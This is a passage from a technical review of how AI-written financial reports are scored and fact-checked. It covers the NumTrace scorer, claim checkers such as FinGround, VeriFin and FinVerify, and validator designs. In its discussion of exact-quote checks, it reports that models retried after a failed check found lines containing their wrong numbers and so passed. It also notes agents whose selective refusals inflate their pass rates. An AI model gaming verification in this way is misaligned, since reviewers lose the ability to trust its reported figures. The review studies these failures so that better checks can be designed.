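Of the 216 rules behind the reference answers, only 22 follow an outside authority such as the SEC's instructions. The other 194 are the researchers' own choices, and other reasonable choices would change some of the answers. For example, the reference answers to nine of the 12 questions on long-term debt include the part due within a year, although the XBRL definition doesn't state this. A programmer who had only the written rules reproduced 443 of 444 sampled answers, which shows that the code follows the rules but not that the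 rules are right.

This is probably less of a problem than it sounds. Accepting only the primary answer, not the listed alternatives, changed the binding pass rates by at most half a point. The agents did worst on the rules for 13F units and group totals, and those rules are among the 22 that come from outside.

A bigger issue is what counts as a right number, wrong account error. If an agent copies its inputs correctly and does the arithmetic correctly, but the result differs from the reference answer, the scorer records a pass on value and a failure on binding. Some of these are just wrong answers, for example because the agent chose the wrong formula. The researchers also give the results without them:

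| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right number, wrong account errors | 90 | 71 | 233 |
| Errors that are only a mismatched result | 39 | 37 | 103 |
| Share of failing claims, with these included | 82% | 77% | 68% |
| Share of failing claims, with these removed | 72% | 62% | 54% |

On the narrower count, such errors made up about 3.5% of Claude's scored claims, 2.5% of GPT's and 8.3% of DeepSeek's. They were still the majority of failures for every agent. But the value check ignores scale and doesn't compare signs with the reference answer, which makes it so lenient that few other errors could have counted as failures.

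The scorer's labels for the type of error are also rough. It labeled only 12% of the errors, about 47, as entity or scope errors, even though 86 group claims gave a single filer's position. It must have recorded many of those 86 under another field, most likely concept, the label it gives to a calculated result that doesn't match.

### Fixing the scorer

The first version of the scorer made the agents look far worse. When the researchers examined a sample of 224 of Claude's failures, they found that 172 were scoring errors. For example, the scorer had misread periods written in ordinary words and had treated refusals as missing answers. The researchers fixed all 18 kinds of error they found, and in a new sample of 78 failures only two were scoring errors.

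The fixes raised Claude's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8%, with the same reports, reference answers and documents. The failure rate fell from 29.2% to 6.2%, so nearly four-fifths of the apparent failures were not the agent's errors. The 23-point gain is much larger than any difference between the three agents. If the researchers had published the first results, readers would have concluded that Claude gets the meaning of almost a third of its numbers wrong.

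Other benchmarks have had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific papers, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive harness. The effect of the fixes is harder to isolate here than in NumTrace, where only the scorer changed, and Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard attributes most of the gain to the new harness.

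The researchers found the scorer's faults by reading Claude's reports, then applied it to GPT and DeepSeek without further changes. Faults that only show up in those two agents' writing may remain. One known fault is that the scorer matches a bare year to the wrong fiscal year, which probably makes DeepSeek's deferred compensation results look worse than they are.

### An analyst's second opinion

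To test the finished scorer, a financial analyst with seven years of experience checked 360 claims against the filings. Half of the claims had passed every check, and the other half had failed at least one. The analyst also saw labels from two language models, which may have influenced some of the judgments.

About 20% of the claims that the scorer failed on binding were correct, and about 5% of those it passed were wrong. Passes are far more common, so the wrongly passed claims affect the overall pass rate more. Weighted to represent all the scored claims, the binding pass rate was 88.0% according to the analyst and 90.6% according to the scorer. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, so the scorer may overstate the rate slightly.

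The scorer does seem too lenient on group questions. The sample included 14 group claims that it had passed on binding and 59 that it had failed. The analyst judged 11 of the 14 wrong and only one of the 59 correct. Fourteen claims is a small number, but the true pass rate on groups is probably below the 42% to 49% that the scorer found.

The analyst also rejected 26 of the 31 value failures in the sample, which puts the share of claims with correct digits at 99.7%. These agents almost never miscopy a number, and DeepSeek's lower value score comes mostly from scorer errors. This is the best evidence for the benchmark's main point, because a checker that only looks for the digits in the source would find almost nothing wrong.

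### Refusals and unscored claims

Zhu and colleagues don't rank the agents, because each pass rate covers only the items that the agent answered and the scorer could check. Claude refused to answer 17.4% of the requested items and GPT 17.8%, but DeepSeek refused only 3.3%. Some refusals were correct, because the filing doesn't report the figure. But at most 7% of the items lacked a reference answer or had nothing to report, so more than half of Claude's and GPT's refusals were on items that had an answer.

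An agent can raise its pass rate a lot by refusing some items. Suppose two agents face 100 items. The first refuses 17 and gets 78 of the other 83 right, for a pass rate of 94%. The second refuses three and gets 82 of the other 97 right, for a pass rate of 85%. The second gives four more correct answers but three times as many wrong ones (15 against five). The first is safer for a reader who checks nothing, though an analyst who checks every figure anyway might prefer the second.

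The share of claims that the scorer couldn't check also varies, from 4.3% for GPT to 20.8% for DeepSeek and 36.8% for Claude. It usually couldn't check a claim because the passage the agent cited contained no number that the benchmark had linked to a known fact. The accuracy of these claims is unknown. If Claude's 847 unscored claims were wrong much more often than its scored ones, its true error rate would be well above 6.2%.

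Claude and GPT are too close to rank. GPT is slightly ahead on binding in the scorer's results, while Claude is ahead in the analyst's, by 94.4% to 89.7%, with wide margins of error on both. DeepSeek comes last in both assessments, and its binding pass rate on Form 13F was 10 to 22 percentage points below Claude's. But it attempted many items that the other two refused, and some of those were probably the hardest.

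## Experiments with automatic claim checkers

Without an answer key like NumTrace's, a checker has to find the right filing data, work out what each number should be, and abstain if it can't. Three finance checkers of this kind, FinGround, VeriFin and FinVerify, came out in 2026. They build on an older method for general text and were tested mostly on short answers.

### Splitting a text into claims

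Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check each of them against a chosen source. The score is

FActScore = (facts that the source supports) / (all facts in the text).

The researchers chose to check atomic facts because a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts, as about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. In their main test, people checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 58.3%. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that SAFE, a 2024 method, also splits a text into atomic facts but searches Google for each one.

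The score assumes that every fact is either clearly supported or clearly unsupported, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies roughly fit these assumptions, but company reports fit them less well. A wrong revenue figure matters more than a wrong founding date, and two filings can give different figures for the same year after a restatement.

The splitting can also go wrong. If "Norvane's revenue outside Asia was $3.1 billion" becomes "Norvane's revenue was $3.1 billion", the checker will refute something the report didn't claim. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) warns that after a bad split, the final verdict can be wrong even if the checker judges every part correctly. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), the evidence on whether splitting helps is mixed.

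Ratios and margins may not appear in a filing, so the checker has to recalculate them instead of looking for a supporting passage. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this on 200 claims that required a calculation. Its system caught all of the errors, while FActScore's general method caught 57%. The two systems differ in several ways, so recalculation may not explain the whole gap.

### FinGround and a margin worked out by hand

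FinGround first searches the filings, keeping each table cell together with its row and column headings. It then splits the answer into claims and sorts them into six types, each with its own check:

| Type | Example of a wrong claim | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue was $42.3 billion (it was $38.7 billion) | Match the table cell |
| Temporal | Revenue fell in the third quarter (it was the second) | Compare the dates |
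| Entity | Jane Smith is the finance chief (she runs operations) | Match the name to the role |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 15% (it grew 8%) | Recalculate the change |
| Regulatory | A reference to an invented rule | Look up the rule |
| Computational | Gross margin was 62.4% (it was 58.1%) | Rebuild the formula |

For the last type, FinGround picks one of 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from table cells and recalculates the result, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding. It labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and rewrites any that aren't supported.

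One of the paper's examples is easy to follow by hand. An answer stated that a company's operating margin had improved by 3.2 percentage points. Operating income was $12.1 billion on revenue of $52.3 billion in 2023, and $10.8 billion on $49.1 billion in 2022:

12.1 / 52.3 = 23.14%

10.8 / 49.1 = 22.00%

23.14 − 22.00 = 1.14 percentage points

FinGround caught the error, but its rewrite gave the improvement as 1.2 points when it should have been 1.1.

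This example also shows how much the verdict depends on the tolerance. If 0.5% means half a percent of the result, the limit is about 0.006 points, and even the correctly rounded 1.1 fails. If it means half a percentage point, the wrong 1.2 passes. In a test claim from *MFMDQwen* (2026), a company's working capital deficit rises from $84,255 to $116,603, an increase of "approximately 38.33%". The exact figure is 38.39%, and the dataset labels the claim refuted. But the claim would pass with a relative tolerance of 0.5%, and most analysts would probably accept it.

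On 1,200 test answers, FinGround's detector reached an F1 score of 91.4%, compared with 76.7% for FActScore. The detector is a small model trained on GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o scored 95.0%. In a test of 50 claims with values within 5% of the truth, the detector found only 71.4% of the errors. Readers are also likely to miss errors this small.

Better search might account for some of FinGround's advantage, so Guo and colleagues gave the other systems the same retrieved evidence. On FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, this lowered the share of unsupported claims in GPT-4o's answers from 18.6% to 11.3%. FinGround's share was 3.6%, so checking and rewriting removed about two-thirds of the remaining unsupported claims. However, FinGround did not answer more questions correctly. It got 75.1% right, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o with the same evidence.

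Rewriting can also introduce errors. In a sample of 300 rewritten claims, 4.1% contained a new error. The share of answers with a new error rose to 7.9% when FinGround rewrote two claims, and to 14.3% with three or more, though these subgroups were small. FinGround can instead delete unsupported claims, which avoids new errors but leaves gaps in the answer.

Twenty-four analysts at one financial firm tried FinGround for four weeks, on 1,847 queries about 43 filings. Twenty of them rated it at least 4 out of 5 for practical acceptability. The analysts liked citations that named the row and column of a table cell, because they could check these in seconds. They most valued explanations that put the two conflicting numbers side by side.

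The analysts reported 27 errors that FinGround missed. The paper gives this as a false negative rate of 3.8%, but 27 is 1.5% of the queries, so the rate must use a different denominator. The true number of misses is probably higher, because the analysts could report only the ones they noticed. The pilot had no control group, so it doesn't show whether FinGround reduced errors in the analysts' work.

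All the test answers for the main F1 score came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old models. The score fell to about 88% on answers from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NumTrace found that newer agents rarely miscopy a number and more often give it the wrong meaning. A detector trained on GPT-4o-era mistakes may therefore do worse on their reports.

### VeriFin and the solver

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses Z3, a free solver from Microsoft, to reach its final verdict. A solver is a program that determines whether any set of values can meet every condition in a list at once. For example, it would find that x can be both above 2 and below 5, but not both above 5 and below 2.

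One question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. Suppose an agent answers $57,467 million, which is the 2024 figure. VeriFin would give Z3 these conditions, in millions of dollars:

- research and development = 34,550
- selling, general and administrative = 27,601
- total = research and development + selling, general and administrative
- the total is within 0.5 of 57,467

The first three conditions force the total to be 62,151, so the fourth can't hold. Z3 reports the conflict and identifies the conditions that cause it. An answer of $62,151 million would meet all four.

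A spreadsheet could do this sum. The difficult part is choosing the conditions, and VeriFin does that before the solver runs:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes which measure, period, unit and inputs to use.
2. A program looks for an XBRL fact that matches each input's concept, period and unit, and takes the value from that fact.
3. The program looks for a formula in the question, then in the calculation rules that the company filed with its tags, then in a list of standard definitions, and finally in the filing's text.
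4. Z3 compares the result with the agent's answer.

If an input or a formula is missing, VeriFin abstains. Its tolerance is half a unit in the last digit the filing reports, or 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal. In the margin example, this rule would accept 1.1, which is 0.04 from the calculated value, and reject 1.2, which is 0.06 away.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers by six models to three sets of questions. In all 18 combinations, it never accepted an answer known to be wrong. The largest set, XBRLFiling, has 600 questions about subtotals in annual reports. For four of the models, the researchers compared VeriFin with an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the question, the evidence and the answer and then accepts or rejects the answer:

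| Answers by | Wrong answers the judge accepted | Wrong answers VeriFin accepted | Wrong answers VeriFin rejected | Right answers VeriFin rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 456 | 0 | 460 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 167 | 0 | 482 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B | 87 | 0 | 231 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 37 |

VeriFin is clearly useful for the weaker models. GPT-5.5, however, got only three of the 600 questions wrong, so its answers were 99.5% accurate without VeriFin. VeriFin caught those three errors but also rejected 37 correct answers. Using it is worthwhile only if one wrong number does more harm than about 12 unnecessary checks, which may well be true of a published report.

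The other two sets were harder for GPT-5.5, and its judge was much too lenient on them. The percentages imply that the judge accepted 66 of 67 answers to questions from FinanceBench, a set about company filings, and that nine of those 66 were wrong. VeriFin accepted 34 answers, all correct, but abstained on 20 and rejected six correct ones.

The lack of false accepts is impressive, but the tests suited VeriFin. The researchers built XBRLFiling from the same kind of filed calculation rules that VeriFin uses to check answers, and 19 of the 59 entries in VeriFin's list of standard measures are specific to FinanceBench. *SoK* also overstates one result by reporting that VeriFin accepted none of "600 incorrect test claims", when only 92 of the 600 claims were incorrect.

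VeriFin's false rejections often began with the plan. In one case, it compared a correct answer about fiscal 2025 with facts from fiscal 2026. In another, it confused net property and equipment with the gross amount. These were binding errors by the checker, and they led the solver to correctly find a conflict, but with the wrong facts.

### FinVerify and its five protocols

FinVerify adds checks to this approach. Guan and colleagues turned the five categories from their study of 190 wrong agent trajectories into five sets of rules, which they call protocols:

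| Protocol | Question it answers | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | Was each source public by the date in question? | SEC filing dates |
| Source fidelity | Does the evidence contain the inputs? | Quotes and XBRL facts |
| Comparability | Do the inputs share a period, unit, entity and basis? | Details recorded for each input |
| Accounting integrity | Is the arithmetic right, and does it fit the accounts? | A repeat calculation and the filing's own formulas |
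| Financial-model fidelity | Is this the right definition of the measure? | The question or a list of definitions |

In the standard version, a language model first extracts the requested measure and the inputs to the calculation. It must give an exact quote for each input, along with the period, unit and entity. A program then discards any quote that doesn't appear in the evidence or doesn't contain the number. Fixed rules determine which protocols apply.

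FinVerify accepts a claim only if it passes every protocol that applies. It rejects the claim if any of these protocols finds a violation, and abstains if none does but a check lacks evidence.

In the paper's example, an agent calculated Texas Instruments' current assets for fiscal 2025 by adding cash, short-term investments, receivables and prepaid expenses, and got $8,946 million. The claim passed four protocols because the inputs were in the filing and the addition was correct. But the company's filed formula for current assets also includes inventories of $4,804 million, which bring the total to $13,750 million. FinVerify rejected the claim because it used that formula. The paper presents this as a check by the Z3 solver, although the XBRLFiling tests recalculated the totals without a solver.

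### Why an exact quote isn't enough

The quote rule stops a model from inventing evidence, but the model can still quote the right line and take the number from the wrong column. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) measured how often this happens. Ten small open models answered 1,000 questions about recent filings and had to give the page and an exact quote containing the number. For 125 of the questions, the pages didn't contain the answer.

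Depending on the model and setup, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 gave a wrong value for an answerable question and still passed every check. When the models answered once without extended reasoning, 57% of these errors were in the scale or unit, and 30% were values from the wrong period or column of the right line. For example, a model asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025 quoted the correct line, which contains four numbers, but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145.

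Asking models to try again after a failed check made them more accurate overall, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models it significantly increased that number. A model can pass the check by finding a line that contains its wrong number. Report-writing systems that block a figure and ask for another attempt may have the same problem. Nandula suggests also requiring the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units, which would address most of these errors.

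FinVerify compares periods and units, but it relies on a model to read them from the evidence. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the model can misread them, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

### Where FinVerify helped and where it didn't

Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on five sets of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 served both as the LLM judge and as the language model inside FinVerify. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right:

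| Answers | Precision with no check | LLM judge | FinVerify | FinVerify abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step agent answers | 46.8% | 56.4% | 76.7% | 67 of 357 |
| FinanceBench | 67.2% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 17 of 67 |
| XBRLFiling | 83.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 4 of 600 |
| FinQA | 83.9% | 85.2% | 89.0% | 83 of 600 |
| TAT-QA | 90.9% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 39 of 600 |

The gain was largest on the agent answers, but more than a fifth of those that FinVerify accepted were still wrong. The researchers had also derived the five protocols from the errors in this set, so FinVerify may do worse on new data.

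On XBRLFiling, the judge's precision was already 98.4%. FinVerify's main advantage there was that it rejected only 17 correct answers, while the judge rejected 247. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the judge had only an excerpt, while FinVerify could use the tags and formulas from the whole filing.

Gains were small on FinQA and TAT-QA, where the evidence was only a passage and a table. Without tags, a program has no label showing which concept or period a table cell belongs to, and no filed formula lists the parts of a total. FinVerify could still check that the inputs appeared in the evidence and that the arithmetic was right. But if an agent takes operating income from the wrong column and divides it correctly, its answer passes both checks. On TAT-QA, FinVerify rejected only four wrong answers and accepted 43. There was also less room for improvement, since 91% of the answers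 with a number were already right.

The FinVerify and VeriFin teams checked the same Claude Haiku 4.5 answers to two of the question sets, though the paper doesn't compare the two checkers. On XBRLFiling, VeriFin accepted 455 right answers and no wrong ones, and FinVerify accepted 484 right answers and one wrong one. On FinanceBench, VeriFin accepted 28 right answers and no wrong ones, and FinVerify accepted 29 right answers and four wrong ones. Some of those four may be labelling errors. In one, the agent answered 20.0 and the reference answer was "approximately $20 billion".

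### The price of abstaining

A checker can raise its precision by accepting less. The agent answers show how much FinVerify gave up:

| Verdict | FinVerify, right answers | FinVerify, wrong answers | LLM judge, right answers | LLM judge, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69 | 21 | 155 | 120 |
| Rejected | 65 | 135 | 12 | 69 |
| Abstained | 33 | 34 | 0 | 1 |

FinVerify accepted 11% of the wrong answers, compared with the judge's 63%, but it also accepted only 41% of the right ones, compared with the judge's 93%. Almost a third of its rejections were mistakes, even though it is supposed to reject an answer only when it has proved a violation. Its abstentions were split evenly between right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate which was more likely.

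Precision also depends on who wrote the answers. If a share *p* of the answers is right, and the checker accepts a share *a* of the right ones and a share *b* of the wrong ones, then

precision = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

For FinVerify on the agent answers, *p* is 0.468, *a* is 0.413 and *b* is 0.111, which gives a precision of 76.7%. If 95% of the answers had been right, the same *a* and *b* would have given a precision of 98.6%, even though the checker would be no better. Precision is therefore hard to compare across benchmarks.

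If a memo has 50 checkable claims and 95% of them are right, FinVerify would accept about 20 and leave the other 30 for a person, at the rates from the agent answers. At its rates on XBRLFiling, it would accept about 46 and leave four. The counts for a real memo would probably fall between these, depending on how many of its numbers come straight from tagged statements.

### LLM judges can be too strict or too lenient

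Without fixed rules, a judge's strictness varies with the model and the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted most of the wrong agent answers but rejected 333 of the 483 right answers on FinQA. GPT-5.5 accepted nearly everything on FinanceBench.

The results were even more extreme in *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026), which gave models 43 correct sets of financial statements and 62 with an error added, and asked whether the numbers in each set were consistent. Nine of the 14 complete runs flagged at least 95% of the correct sets as wrong. Seven of those runs, including ones with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 43.

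The models' arithmetic was usually right. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. But the simplified statement left out some of Cisco's other current assets. The prompt probably contributed to this mistake, because its checklist implied that such sums should match the totals.

With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. But some of the added errors had decimals that stood out among whole numbers. When Panda rounded these decimals, the share of errors Claude caught fell to 79%.

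Fixed rules have a similar problem. On the full set of 1,942 added errors, a program that checked 15 accounting relationships made no false alarms but caught only 53%. With 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every correct statement. Some of the extra rules didn't hold for real companies. Investing cash flow, for example, includes more than capital expenditures.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) concludes that a judge in finance should be "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth." It recommends comparing a judge's scores with human ratings and having experts review them periodically. The results above support this because the same model can fail in opposite directions on two tasks.

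### Wrong tags and company-specific measures

VeriFin and FinVerify work best when a filing has XBRL tags, but companies can get the tags wrong. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (2026) cites earlier studies that found missing elements, incorrect amounts and wrong signs. If a company tags a $30 million cost as −$30 million, a checker that relies on the tag may reject a report that gives the correct figure.

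XBRL US, an industry body, publishes rules that flag such errors, for example when a value is negative but never should be, or when parts don't add up to their total. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a competition based on three of these rules. Entries must give, for each case, the value that the filing reports and the value that its own accounting relationships imply. The best entries got both right in 97.8% of 680 cases. All the cases came from flagged filings, so the competition doesn't show how common wrong tags are.

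Finding the right fact can be hard even when the tags are correct. Beskorovainyi's program made most of its remaining errors where several facts fitted the question equally well, such as values of the same concept for different parts of a company. A sentence in a report can be just as ambiguous as those questions.

Other numbers have no standard tag, or no tag at all. Companies invent tags and rename lines from one year to the next. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) notes that most forms other than the 10-K and 10-Q carry no XBRL facts, and neither do annual reports from before 2009. Many non-GAAP measures appear only in earnings releases, so a checker that depends on tags can't look them up. Panda dropped seven of 50 large companies, mostly financial, because they used non-standard tags or lacked key lines.

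A standard definition can also make a checker reject a correct claim. Suppose Norvane has operating cash flow of $500 million, capital expenditures of $200 million and lease payments of $40 million, and it subtracts both expenditures and lease payments to get "free cash flow" of $260 million. The usual definition doesn't subtract lease payments, so it gives $300 million. VeriFin checks its list of standard definitions before the filing's text, so it would probably reject a report that correctly gave the company's own figure. A better rule for company reports would be to look for the company's definition first.

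### Explanations and forecasts

Some claims can't be checked against filings. If an agent forecasts that revenue will reach $250 billion in 2029, no filing reports that year's revenue yet. A checker can test whether the forecast follows from the stated growth rate, or whether the company has given the same guidance, but not whether the forecast will come true.

Explanations are only a little easier to check. A checker can verify that the report gives the same reason as management, but it can't determine from the filing whether management was right. Hall and colleagues leave out questions that require only interpretation.

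True claims can also mislead. *SoK* points out that readers may infer more from a sound claim than the evidence supports. The Home Depot memo's claim that net sales grew 14.1% would pass all three checkers if the inputs were right, even though sales at existing stores had barely grown. To catch this, a checker would have to detect what the memo left out.

### From short answers to whole reports

None of the three papers tests a checker on complete company reports. VeriFin's questions require numerical answers, and most of the answers in FinVerify's tests are single numbers. FinVerify's agent answers are closest to a report because they have several parts, and FinVerify rejects an answer that omits a required part. But it gives one verdict on the whole answer, so a reader may still have to work out which parts are sound.

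The test questions usually state the company, measure and period directly. But in a report, the checker must also find the claims and work out what "the quarter" or "the segment" refers to, which may be given only in a heading two paragraphs earlier.

False alarms also add up over a long document. VeriFin rejected 37 of GPT-5.5's 597 right answers on XBRLFiling, or 6.2%. The Codex memos that Luo and colleagues studied, also written with GPT-5.5, averaged 63 claims, of which about 51 were checkable and about one was refuted. At VeriFin's rate, a reviewer would see about three false alarms per memo, compared with about one real error. Reviewing the flagged claims would still be far less work than checking all 51 by hand, provided the checker doesn't also abstain on a large share of them.

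## Report writers that reject unsourced numbers

When a checker runs after a report is written, someone has to deal with every claim it flags. Some developers instead build the check into the writing process, so that numbers without a source are left out. Luo and colleagues prohibited unsupported figures in their agents' prompt, but a model might not follow its prompt. A program can enforce the rule by comparing every number in a draft with a whitelist of permitted numbers.

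*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source prototype that rejects unsourced numbers. It answers questions about public companies in three to six sentences, so its output is closer to a paragraph of an earnings note than to a full report. Python code calculates the figures and stores them in labelled notes. A small language model, Mistral-7B, then writes the answer from these notes and from labelled passages of text. The model is instructed to use only those facts, cite their labels, copy numbers exactly, keep to the length limit and give no investment advice.

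### A three-sentence draft

Suppose someone asks how revenue at the invented company Norvane Tools changed in the second quarter. The system has two notes and one passage:

- **N1:** Revenue was $352 million, up 10.0% from the first quarter ($320 million).
- **N2:** Revenue was up 17.3% from a year earlier ($300 million).
- **P1:** Management credits demand for cordless tools and expects sales to grow 12% next year.

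Mistral writes this draft:

> Revenue was $352 million, up 10.0% from the first quarter (N1) and 17.3% from a year earlier (N2). Management expects growth of 12% next year (P1).

The validator, a short piece of code, accepts a draft only if it passes two tests:

1. Every label cited in the draft belongs to a real note or passage.
2. Every number in the draft appears in a note.

The draft passes the first test but fails the second, because the 12% appears only in a passage. The validator rejects the whole draft, even though the third sentence is accurate and correctly cited.

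The system then runs Mistral once more with the same prompt. If the new third sentence is "Management credited demand for cordless tools (P1)", the draft passes and the reader sees it. If the new draft repeats the 12%, the system discards it and fills in a template from the notes. The reader then gets the revenue figures but nothing from management.

Either way, every number on the page comes from code. But the rule checks only whether a number appears somewhere in the notes, not what it refers to. As published, it would accept "revenue rose 17.3% from the first quarter (N1)", because 17.3% is in the notes, and it would also accept "revenue fell 10.0%". A whitelist stops invented numbers, but not the binding errors that made up most failures in NumTrace.

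### Two validated answers about the wrong company

Rajpurohit and colleagues say the validator doesn't check whether a note concerns the right company, whether a cited passage supports its sentence, or whether the answer covers the whole question. The system made all three kinds of error when they tried it live on November 6, 2026.

When asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, the unfinished prototype reported revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from the previous quarter and 31.5% from a year earlier. Every number matched a note, the arithmetic was right, and the validator accepted the first draft. But the prototype was still using a sample file, and the figures in it were for AMD, a rival chipmaker. The answer left out margins because the code calculates only changes in revenue. It also cited a passage for a statement that the passage doesn't contain.

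The system also failed on a question about the tone of Alphabet's latest 10-K. It reused the AMD items from the NVIDIA question and presented AMD's revenue growth as Alphabet's. Only the chart was labeled "sample data".

The sample file is a temporary problem, but any system that stores evidence for several companies could mix up one company's evidence with another's. Comparing the company in each note with the one in the question would catch this, and the researchers plan to add that check.

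The validator was tested live on only these two answers. Both passed on the first attempt, so the test never reached the retry or the template. The researchers haven't measured how accurate or well cited the answers are overall, and they don't report how often the validator rejects a good draft.

They did measure the benefit of leaving arithmetic to code. Mistral-7B got 29 of 100 financial calculations right, the newer Ministral 3 8B got 72, and GPT-5 got 49 of 50. Python scored 100%, but it also produced the answer key. Arithmetic is therefore a fairly weak reason to adopt this design with a strong model. Access to data made a bigger difference. The share prices Mistral gave were off by 210% on average without a live quote, but all ten were exact when it had one.

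### When the evidence itself is wrong

A validator that compares a draft with the writer's own evidence can't catch an error in that evidence. To measure this, Rajpurohit and colleagues took 60 questions about company filings from the FinRank benchmark. They raised or lowered one figure in each supporting passage by 18% or 27% and had Mistral-7B answer from the altered text. All of its answers were wrong. Checking them against the altered passages caught 35%, and checking them against the original passages caught 77%. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model tested on 40 questions, the rates were 68% and 90%.

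Asking several times didn't help. Mistral's five answers to each question agreed with one another about as often when the passage was altered (59%) as when it was correct (55%).

The 77% is an upper limit, because the researchers gave the check the passage with the right answer, which a real system would first have to find. Even with unaltered passages, Mistral's answers were wrong half the time, and neither check lowered that share. The researchers attribute these errors to the difficulty of extracting figures from raw tables. A figure taken from the wrong row still appears in the filing, so searching for the number won't expose the mistake.

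### Slots and locked claims

Code can also insert the numbers, so the model never types them. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this in reports on brain scans and clinical trials. In a *hybrid template*, the model chooses which values go into reserved slots, and code prints them. In *claim-locked reporting*, code first creates the permitted claims, each with its source, numbers, direction (such as an increase) and the strongest wording allowed. It then prints the numbers, and the model writes only the connecting text.

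| Method | Same numbers across runs (brain scans) | Direction reversed (trials) | Time per report (brain scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 12.0% | 112 seconds |
| Free writing, then a checking pass | 15.2% | 10.1% | 295 seconds |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 14.3% | 124 seconds |
| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 0.0% | 77 seconds |

The first measure is the overlap between the numbers in repeated reports on the same data. If two reports each contain three numbers and share two of them, the overlap is two out of four different numbers, or 50%.

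Slots made the numbers more stable but didn't stop the model from reversing results. Human reviewers read 120 trial reports per method and found 17 reversals with the hybrid template and 14 with free writing, too small a difference to mean much. The same kind of error could easily occur in a company report. If the model picks adjusted net income for a sentence about net income, the code will copy the adjusted figure accurately, but the sentence will be wrong.

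The zero for locked claims is less impressive because the dataset already labelled each result as an increase or a decrease, and code copied that label into the report. In finance, someone would have to build the list of claims from filings, and most of the errors in the agent logs began with finding the right evidence. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a report can be "reproducibly incorrect", since a mistake in the list would appear in every version of it.

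A standard factuality score could also lead developers to reject this design. FActScore ranked the claim-locked reports last of seven methods. It gave a perfect score to a free-form report that reused a trial's numbers but reversed its result, and zero to a claim-locked report that correctly stated a rise from 2.77 to 5.76.

### Exact passages and verification marks

Some designs let the model write the number but make it easier to check. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had models insert references to the fields of a data table as they wrote. They found in a human study that these references can make checking easier. *Traceable Text* (2024) explores linking individual phrases of a summary to the source text. FinVeriQA shows the cited text and a record of each step, which its developers used to find the failures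 in their live test.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) has the display software check each number. The model wraps a number in a tag that names a database record. The software compares the number with the record and adds a "verified" mark if they match or shows a warning if they don't. A number without a tag appears unmarked. Because the software adds the mark, the model can't fake one by typing a tick.

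Whether a number passes depends heavily on the rounding rule. In the paper's demonstration, the database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the software flagged it because the rule required an exact match. If the rule allows rounding to a whole number, 6% passes. But the paper's introduction uses 6%, when the official figure was 5.7%, as an example of the errors the software is meant to prevent.

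The comparison also covers only the value, so a sentence that gave the Philippine figure as Indonesia's growth would still get its mark. Solatorio proves that the software never marks a number that fails the rule, but reports no error rates from real use.

### Flags for missing figures

A system can mark a figure as missing when it can't find it. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (Alexandrou and Pramatari, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on start-ups for a Greek investment fund. The system takes accounts from the Greek business registry and cites each figure to a PDF and page number. If a company has no registry number, an agent searches commercial databases such as Crunchbase. If that search fails, the agent writes "Not Found" in place of the figure.

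Readers can therefore tell official figures, commercial estimates and gaps apart. The design is sensible, but a language model extracts the page numbers, so they could also be wrong. The paper doesn't measure how often they are right or whether the agent ever fills a gap anyway.

"Not found" is also safer than "not disclosed" because it stays true if the agent overlooked the figure. Codex's false statements in the memo study used the wording "not disclosed".

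A flag like this differs from a leftover placeholder, even if both read "source needed". The system writes the flag deliberately after a search fails, and a reviewer can act on it. A useful flag might read "Needs source: Norvane's 2025 capital expenditures; not found in the 10-K or fourth-quarter release". A leftover placeholder means that a step broke, and it doesn't show whether anyone searched. Software can count the flags and block publication until a reviewer has dealt with each one. Without that block, a flag may reach the reader and be no more useful than a placeholder.

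### Releasing only certified numbers

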